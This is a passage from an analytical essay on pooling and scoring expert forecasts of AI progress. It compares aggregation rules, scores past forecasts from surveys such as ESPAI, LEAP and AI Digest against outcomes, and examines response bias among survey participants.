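Their explanation was that forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information. Ten people who each say 60% for different reasons together have much better grounds for confidence than any one of them does. The model behind this explanation assumes a large group whose members shrink their forecasts toward 50% by the right amount and are otherwise equally likely to guess too high or too low. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

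*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports the strongest test, which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. The method takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power fitted to the data, and it beat several standard rules. Its derivation assumes a particular distribution of forecasts. As *Aggregating forecasts* points out, the real forecasts didn't follow that distribution, but the method still had a better Brier score than the mean or the median.

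How much to sharpen depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates the problem with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. An observer should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two observers both say 2/3, the best pooled forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw separate flips of the coin.

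*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines sharpening as moving a forecast away from the base rate, because 50% is often the wrong reference point. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. The paper also shows that when experts share much of their information, it can be right to move the pooled forecast back toward the base rate instead.

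AI researchers read many of the same papers and have seen the same models come out, so the case for sharpening their pooled forecast is weak. It's also unclear which base rate to use, since machines have never before matched people at every task. Sharpening the published HLMI curve anyway, with *a* = 2, would make the forecast look far more confident without adding any information. The probability for 2031 would fall from 20% to 6% and the probability for 2110 would rise from 80% to 94%, while the 50% date would stay at 2047.

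A more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, passes the averaged probability through another adjustable curve and can make the pool wider or narrower. But *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that its parameters have to come from training data. Weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, but HLMI will arrive at most once, so there are no past arrivals to use as training data.

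### The 2023 answers under different rules

Adamczewski's merged forecast for 2023 reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the published HLMI forecast, but he both merged HLMI with FAOL and switched from averaging probabilities to taking the median. To separate the two effects, we need a merged forecast that averages probabilities. He gives no dates for one, but we can estimate them. Because both questions get equal weight, the merged curve is halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves in every year. In 2110, for example, the HLMI curve is at 80% and his version of the FAOL curve is at 50%, so the merged curve is at 65%.

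| Answers and rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaging probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, averaging probabilities (rough estimate) | 2036 | 2070s | Long after 2110 |
| Merged, median pooling | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging HLMI and FAOL. Using the median has little effect on the 50% date, and Adamczewski says in a footnote that his settings give median years very close to the published ones when he keeps the two apart.

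Using the median instead of the average changes the ends of the curve, moving the 20% date about 12 years later and the 80% date much earlier. The median curve starts below the average curve and later rises above it. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he plotted.

This happens because a minority of respondents can pull the average up at early dates and down at late ones. If a fifth of respondents are sure that HLMI will come within ten years and everyone else says 0%, the average is 20% and the median is 0%. By 2500, most of the FAOL curves are close to 100%, but enough are still low that the average doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the curves do.

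This makes the merged median forecast look oddly confident. It takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, while the average for HLMI alone takes 79, even though the merged forecast also includes the FAOL answers, which differ from the HLMI answers by decades. A reader could easily conclude from the shorter range that experts are surer than the original paper suggested, but the range is shorter only because the median doesn't reflect how far away the minority's answers are.

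Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the average as "very low" and says he chose it only because it gives the same result in both directions. He calls averaging probabilities a reasonable option. The two rules differ mostly in how much weight they give to minority views, so someone who wants to prepare for an early arrival has a good reason to prefer the average, which still counts the forecasters who expect human-level AI soon.

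### Rules that break on real answers

Averaging years works for A and B but fails completely on ESPAI's data. The table gives the raw answers from the half of the HLMI group that named a number of years.

| Probability of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 41 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 1,310 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 457,000 years |

A date can be only a little earlier than the others, but it can be any amount later. One answer of a million years to the 50% question would account for most of that 1,310. For the 90% question, four answers of "never" (recorded as 100,000,000 years) among 875 people would be enough to produce the mean. The theorem that averaging years gives a sharper pool doesn't help here, because a curve that allows for "never" has no mean.

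The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. A single respondent at 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the pool 0%, whatever the other 1,713 people think. One respondent at 100% makes it 100%, and if the survey has one of each, the result is undefined. Many people typed 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer rounds them to 0% or 100%.

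Computers can store a probability of a billionth of a billionth, but they round one minus that number to exactly 1. Adamczewski notes that this gives very high probabilities an unfair advantage, because they become certainties while equally extreme low ones don't.

One way around this is to cap the extreme answers, which statisticians call winsorizing. For example, the analyst can replace everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. But the choice of cap then determines the pooled forecast, for instance when nine people say 50% and one says 0%.

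| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| One in a million | 20% |
| No cap | 0% |

The plain average of the ten answers is 45%, about the same as the result with a 10% cap. Adamczewski found that in the real data, too, averaging probabilities gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with caps at about 10% and 90%, for both HLMI and FAOL.

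He considers such caps extreme because the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates, so it would be strange to distrust those probabilities. This is a fair criticism of averaging probabilities, which in effect ignores the difference between a doubter at 5% and one at 0.01%. But a respondent who enters 0% for HLMI within ten years has probably not considered whether 0.1% would be closer. Adamczewski uses capping only to explore the data, because he thinks the choice of cap is too subjective for a headline result.

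### Showing how much people disagree

Each rule produces a single pooled curve, and the 95% band around it in the published plots is a bootstrap interval. A computer draws 1,714 curves at random, with replacement, from those of the 1,714 respondents, so some people's curves appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the drawn curves, then repeats the procedure many times. The interval for each year spans the middle 95% of these averages.

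The interval is bound to be narrow in a large survey. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't be more than 50 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of the number of respondents, 1,714, gives a standard error of at most 1.2 points. The interval therefore extends at most about 2.4 points on either side of the average, even if half of the respondents said 0% and the other half said 100%.

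Grace and colleagues interpret their narrow interval correctly, but Adamczewski worries that casual readers may mistake it for the range of expert opinion. An interval containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

He replaces the bootstrap interval with a shaded area that shows the middle half of respondents' probabilities for each year. In his merged forecast, the pooled probability for 2048 is 20%, and the middle half runs from 1% to 60%. For 2103, the pooled probability is 80%, and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He chose the middle half because wider ranges, such as the middle 80%, fill so much of the plot that they are barely informative.

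This is a clear improvement, and it doesn't depend on accepting his other choices. But the shaded area should be read with some care, because part of its width comes from people having answered different questions. It combines answers about HLMI with answers about FAOL, and answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. It also relies on fitted curves, because the survey didn't ask anyone about 2048 or 2103.

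For short summaries, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single year. He suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. This is better than giving only "2073", but a reader will still picture a typical expert whose uncertainty spans 55 years. His longer version avoids this by adding the range from 1% to 60%.

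Even a shaded area can't show whether opinion is spread evenly or split into camps. For FAOL in 2080, it would cover the whole range between the respondents near 0% and those near 100%, although few fall in between. A histogram of everyone's probabilities for that year shows the split clearly.

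## How pooled forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of HLMI or FAOL. But the same kinds of people have forecast smaller milestones, such as test scores and solved problems, and researchers have pooled those answers in similar ways. Dozens of these forecasts can now be scored. A set from 2016 turned out about right on average. AI has progressed faster than most of those made since 2022 predicted, with the largest error in mathematics.

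### The 2016 milestones

Besides HLMI, the 2016 round of ESPAI covered 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and writing a top-forty hit. Half of the respondents got fixed-probabilities questions about when each task would be feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition gives a lab a year to build the system, Levermore used the probabilities that each task would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey.

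The medians implied that about nine of the 32 tasks would be feasible by then. Levermore judged that ten were, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some verdicts were subjective and labs don't publish everything they can do. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19 at first and 0.21 after Levermore changed two verdicts. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the corrected version, Levermore gives a score of 0.26 if every forecast date were 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date were two-thirds as far away.

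These comparisons are less precise than they look. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, rather than fitting curves, and treated anything below 10% as 10%. A task with a 50% date five years away therefore counts as 50% likely, but one with a 50% date six years away can count as only 10% likely. This probably explains why moving every date back by only a fifth worsened the original score from 0.19 to 0.25.

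It is also hard to tell how well the experts knew which tasks would come first. Giving every task the same 28% (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22. Shuffling the rounded forecasts among the tasks would score about 0.27 on average, though the single shuffle Levermore tried scored 0.31. So the medians contained some information about the order, but the rounding hid much of it. Levermore judged that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

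### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known outcomes. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

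| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated group's should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were well below that, and the superforecasters' were lower.

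The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So the participants were probably not just cautious about technology in general.

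Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large gain. Yet the median did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, and there is only weak evidence that it beat one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, so assuming no change was hard to beat overall, though it would have done badly on the four AI questions.

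### One year ahead

The best results come from a survey with a short horizon and an unusual sample. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected much faster AI progress than ESPAI's respondents did.

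Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes on five benchmarks related to AI research. The last column shows the predicted gain divided by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Predicted share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
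| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Timing helped the survey's FrontierMath forecast. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of 24% was already higher than the median forecast among people who had answered before the announcement. Forecasts from people who had seen the jump therefore did much to raise the pooled figure to 40%. People who follow the field closely do not always underestimate progress. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 15 people answered the same question (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 2024), and their pooled median of 65.7% was much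 too high.

The AI Digest respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But Binksmith and colleagues had written in May 2025 that the last question couldn't be resolved, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Leaving it out improves the score to 0.14, a large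 change because there are only three questions.

### LEAP's first results

Many of LEAP's questions look further ahead, and AI has already reached two of the experts' median forecasts for 2030.

| Question | Experts' median | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
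| The same test by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

The FrontierMath result, which Todd reports, is the clearest failure. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and the public's median was 50%. The result is slightly less clear-cut because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, as Epoch AI discloses, and because Epoch AI released a revised set of problems in June 2026. Neither seems likely to explain why the score came four years early.

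The programming result is noisy because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025. A reader commented below the post that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems on a set of that size. The forecast of 14% for 2026 was too low on either figure, but the test had too few problems to measure by how much.

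According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median forecast was that AI would manage 3-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, a level it passed before the survey closed. The experts' and superforecasters' medians, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, were still above the May result, with more than seven months left in the year. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks soonest, in 2028, followed by experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

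### Mathematics

The forecasts for mathematics missed by the most years. In Todd's paraphrase, ESPAI respondents in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054 for AI to solve "an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium problem". On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

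How early the milestone came depends on the wording. If only a Millennium problem counts, it came in September 2026, when, according to Todd, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the Millennium problems are only an example and any long-standing problem counts, it came by May 2026, when Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. If the 2024 survey kept the 2016 definition of "feasible", the milestone came when a lab *could* have solved such a problem within a year, which might have been in 2025. On every reading, it came within two years of the survey, while the median respondent expected it to take about thirty.

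A median forecast of thirty years still leaves about a 4.5% chance of success in the first two years if the chance is the same every year. With a gamma curve of shape 1.5, like the one that fits the invented respondent from the beginning, the chance is 1.6%. In a survey with dozens of milestones, a calibrated group should be this surprised once or twice. The miss matters more because LEAP's forecasts erred in the same direction.

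| Forecast | What AI has to do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Solve an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | Solve one independently, with publication in a peer-reviewed journal | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |

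The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). If the Riemann proof counts, the three LEAP forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, though all three depend on a single event. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so no group would score much better than the others. Individuals disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

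The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability...* (2024) sets a harder condition than LEAP's, and the Riemann proof may not meet it because Alpöge guided the approach. Still, the few Metaculus forecasters gave a higher probability of success before 2030 than LEAP's experts gave for their easier version. This again suggests the choice of forecasters can matter more than the details of the milestone.

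In their written explanations, the skeptics on LEAP's panel gave reasonable arguments that turned out to be wrong. Many argued that Olympiad problems yield to known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years. Some panelists also objected, perhaps correctly, that 2027 and even 2030 were almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. To the extent that panelists were forecasting the award, their low probabilities reflect this delay, and the Brier scores above are unfair to them.

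In the summer of 2026, a few months before the first solution, The Decoder still wrote that the six remaining problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people.

### Company leaders and the choice of questions

Todd combined many of these results into a ranking for the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

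One of LEAP's sources fits the rule quite well. Panelists who gave high forecasts for the Millennium problems often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half", which meant July 2026 at the latest. According to Todd, the solution came in September, but from OpenAI. Skeptics could cite the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

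A different choice of predictions gives a very different result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were by company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth was the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete.

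The two results are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss in the Ledger and as slightly optimistic for Todd. But neither result comes from a random sample. Memorable predictions tend to be extreme, so a list of them probably makes the people who made them look less accurate than they are. The leaders' most important forecasts, which Murphy and colleagues summarize as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, are also still unresolved.

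Todd's comparison started from an article he published in March 2025 and his own forecasts as a LEAP panelist, so it mostly covers benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where AI has moved quickly. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Groups that predicted slower progress would have scored better if the comparison had included more questions about the wider economy.

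Scoring forecasts before their deadline adds a bias. Suppose that of ten forecasts of test scores for 2030, five will prove too low and five too high. In 2026, a scorer can settle only the ones that AI has already beaten, all of which are too low. The overestimates can't be settled until 2030. The FrontierMath forecast, the 2030 programming forecast and ESPAI's forecast of 2054 were all scored early in this way. They are still wrong, but they can't show how common underestimates are.

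In one of Todd's examples, LEAP panelists underestimated how much work AI would assist with, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The organizers had told them that the starting level was 2%, based on an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, AI's share grew by about 40%, whereas the panelists had expected it to double.

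Even a single detailed forecast can prove too slow on some measures and too fast on others. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, however, Todd reports that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if new estimates by METR were right, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

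### Question forms and pooling rules

There is little evidence on which form of question is more accurate. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date on the fixed-years form was ten years away. The scored answers implied that nine tasks would be feasible, and ten were, so a form that produces later dates would probably have done worse. This only weakly supports the fixed-probabilities form, because the true number of feasible tasks could have been anywhere from 7 to 15.

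The difference between the forms is also less regular for narrow tasks than for HLMI. Levermore compared the answers for ten tasks and found that the fixed-years form gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. For the top-forty hit, one of the five, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance at ten years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 27.5%. The ten-year period ended in 2026, so researchers could now score both forms on the same 32 tasks, with respondents assigned at random, which would be the most direct test available of the two forms.

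The forecasts above are hard to use for comparing pooling rules because nearly all of them are medians, whereas ESPAI's headline dates come from averaging probabilities. LEAP's Millennium question gives some idea of how much the difference could matter. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030. Because a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more, the published quartiles put the average at no less than 20% and probably nearer 30%. Averaging would have scored better here, but it would have scored worse if nobody had solved a problem by 2030. Its advantage is therefore another result of AI having beaten expectations, not evidence that averaging is the better rule.

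No pooling rule can remove an error that all the forecasters share, and a larger sample only makes the pooled forecast settle more firmly around the wrong starting point. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, when a government institute had already measured 45%, and its starting figure for revenue was several months old. LEAP's 2% figure for AI-assisted work introduced the same kind of error.

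### How many separate mistakes?

The misses also share causes, so fewer of them are independent than a list suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If one underlying surprise caused all four, the chances could have been as high as 2.3% and 8.6%, the probabilities the two groups gave for the Olympiad gold alone. The superforecasters were wrong in both cases, but independent misses would mean that their view of AI was hopeless, while a good forecaster is occasionally surprised by a single event they thought unlikely.

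The five benchmark results are probably much closer to one surprise than to five. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Under a standard formula, *n* errors with an average correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If the correlation were 0.8 (an invented figure), errors on five benchmarks would carry about as much information as 1.2 independent errors. Todd describes the same mistake in his own forecasts. He expected a larger gap between FrontierMath, where the answers are known, and original discoveries, but AI mastered both within about a year.

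The 2016 tasks were more varied, and the forecast errors partly cancelled, with text and code tasks coming earlier than forecast and games and robotics tasks later. The differences between tasks matter because HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so it can't arrive before the slowest one. A forecaster whose date for mathematics was thirty years too late could still be right about HLMI if the last task machines learn is rewiring a house. But if AI that is good at mathematics and code speeds up research on everything else, as Lifland and colleagues expect, early progress in those fields should bring the slowest task forward too.

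People who forecast the near future well don't clearly agree about the distant future. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the 2025 questions than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One plausible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores mean for HLMI.

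The organizers of the 2022 tournament also found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100. This doesn't show that short-run and long-run forecasting skill are unrelated, because those beliefs were about catastrophes rather than arrival dates, and the 38 short-run questions were mostly not about AI. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

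## Who answers, and what company staff say

Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected HLMI by 2030, whereas ESPAI's pooled forecast a year earlier gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. AI had advanced in the meantime, but the two surveys also reached very different people. Most of AI Digest's respondents had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. A pooled forecast describes only the views of people who reply, so it matters how they differ from those who don't.

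### Fifteen replies per hundred invitations

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. 1,607 of the addresses didn't work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people took the survey, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 17% in 2022, and about 20% in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, who got 524 replies from 2,652 researchers.

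These response rates are not unusually low. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which suggests that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people would get a response rate of around 10%.

Before the main mailing, the team offered $50 to a random 5% of the researchers and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The team also sent at least four reminders. Paying this well should reduce selection by interest, because $50 also appeals to people who don't care about the future of AI. The pilot was poorly suited to showing whether payment changed the mix of opinions, because each group had only about 1,000 people and the unpaid group got the same offer soon afterwards.

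A low response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, though it doesn't bias a survey by itself. Suppose the researchers who didn't reply would have given HLMI a 40% chance by 2047, compared with the respondents' 50%. With a 15% response rate, the average for all researchers would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%, and the date at which the average reaches 50% would move from 2047 to somewhere between 2051 and 2065. The narrow confidence band around the published curve doesn't account for this error. Inviting more people wouldn't help if the same sorts of people kept replying.

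### Comparing the people who replied with those who didn't

Grace and colleagues looked for participation bias by randomly sampling 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. They used public information to work out, as best they could, each person's gender, region, seniority and type of employer.

| Group | How well the survey reached it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
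| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the people contacted in general |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the people contacted in general |

These gaps distort the forecast only if the missing people think differently. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between most of the characteristics and beliefs about when HLMI will arrive or how it will turn out. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample.

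Respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the people whose HLMI answers the team could sort by region. If the lower response rate in Asia applies to them, their true share would be about 46%. Adding the missing seven percentage points would make the pooled date earlier by roughly 0.07 × 11 years, or a little under a year.

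The same reasoning suggests that the shortage of industry researchers has little effect on the 2047 date. Suppose they make up 30% of non-respondents, and therefore about 18% of respondents. If they give HLMI a 10-point higher chance by 2047 than academics do, restoring their full share would raise the pooled probability by only about one point. But ESPAI is a poor guide to what people in industry think, because it underrepresents them and covers only those who publish.

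### Interest in the subject

Skeptics of these surveys suspect that people who already worry about advanced AI, or who sympathize with the sponsor, are more likely to take part. Comparing demographics can't detect this, because two academics of the same age and with equally many citations may still differ in how much they care about the future of AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funded ESPAI, also support work on catastrophic risks from AI.

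The invitation was deliberately vague, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and gave some of the team's names and affiliations. Anyone curious could find out more, and many researchers already knew the survey. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions, though they may have been busy.

The paper's main reply is that few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

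This doesn't show that enthusiasts replied at a normal rate, because nobody knows how common they are among the researchers who didn't reply. They could be 7.6% of all researchers, or as few as 1.1% if every one of them replied. But their small share of respondents limits how much they could have shifted the average forecast. Even if all of them were certain that HLMI would arrive before 2047, the other respondents would still average 46% for that year, four points below the published figure.

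The limit is much looser if we also count people who had thought "a lot" about the subject. One table in the paper lists 1,113 respondents, about 40% of the sample, who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts. That table may contain an error, though. It has 71% of them seeing more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but another table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more about the issue. If both tables describe the same people, the figures conflict, because the first implies a median above 10%.

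A surplus of respondents interested in advanced AI seems more likely to affect ESPAI's results on risk than its forecast dates. Someone with that interest could expect advanced AI in 2035 or in 2100, so it isn't obvious which way the surplus would move the forecast.

### Where groups differ

The largest difference between groups of ESPAI respondents appeared in 2016. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while those with degrees from North America put it 74 years away. This 44-year gap is more than half as large as the gap between HLMI and FAOL in that round.

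With a gap of 44 years, changing the mix of respondents by ten percentage points could move a pooled date by about four years. With the 11-year gap found in 2023, the same change would move it by about one year. The two gaps aren't quite comparable, because the 2023 figure sets Asia against all other regions combined. Asian-educated researchers gave earlier dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the surveys don't identify the cause.

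Other comparisons turned up little:

| Groups compared in ESPAI 2023 | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| The two original venues and the four new ones, HLMI | About three months |
| The same venues, FAOL | About six years |
| Quarters of the sample by years in the field, HLMI | Not significant |
| Quarters of the sample by number of citations, HLMI | Not significant |

The last two results are weaker than they look, because each quarter contained only about 35 to 65 people. Answers about HLMI vary so much that two groups of this size could easily differ by 12 points, or about six years on the pooled curve, by chance alone. These comparisons could therefore have missed a real difference of a few years between junior and senior researchers.

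Researchers in industry and academia gave similar forecasts of how HLMI would turn out. The median researcher in industry gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia, and the median in both groups was 5% for an extremely bad one. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals.

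So a respondent's job seems to matter less than how they came to take the survey. AI Digest's readers stood out, and so did the attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave the earliest dates of its four groups. Both sets of people had chosen to follow the subject before being surveyed. The same is true of people who choose to work for a company trying to build such systems.

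### What Anthropic's staff expect

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve. They largely agreed about what it could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

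In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, Park (2026) describes several differences between the methods used for the two samples.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August 9–12, 2026 | August 11–23, 2026 |
| Recruitment | Internal company poll | Online panel that people join voluntarily |
| Respondents | 1,334, from every department | 10,980, after removing repeat respondents |
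| Weighting | None | Matched to the adult population |
| Year asked about | 2030 | 2027 for half, 2030 for the other half |
| "Don't know" | Not offered, but people could skip questions | Chosen by 12–21%, depending on the question |

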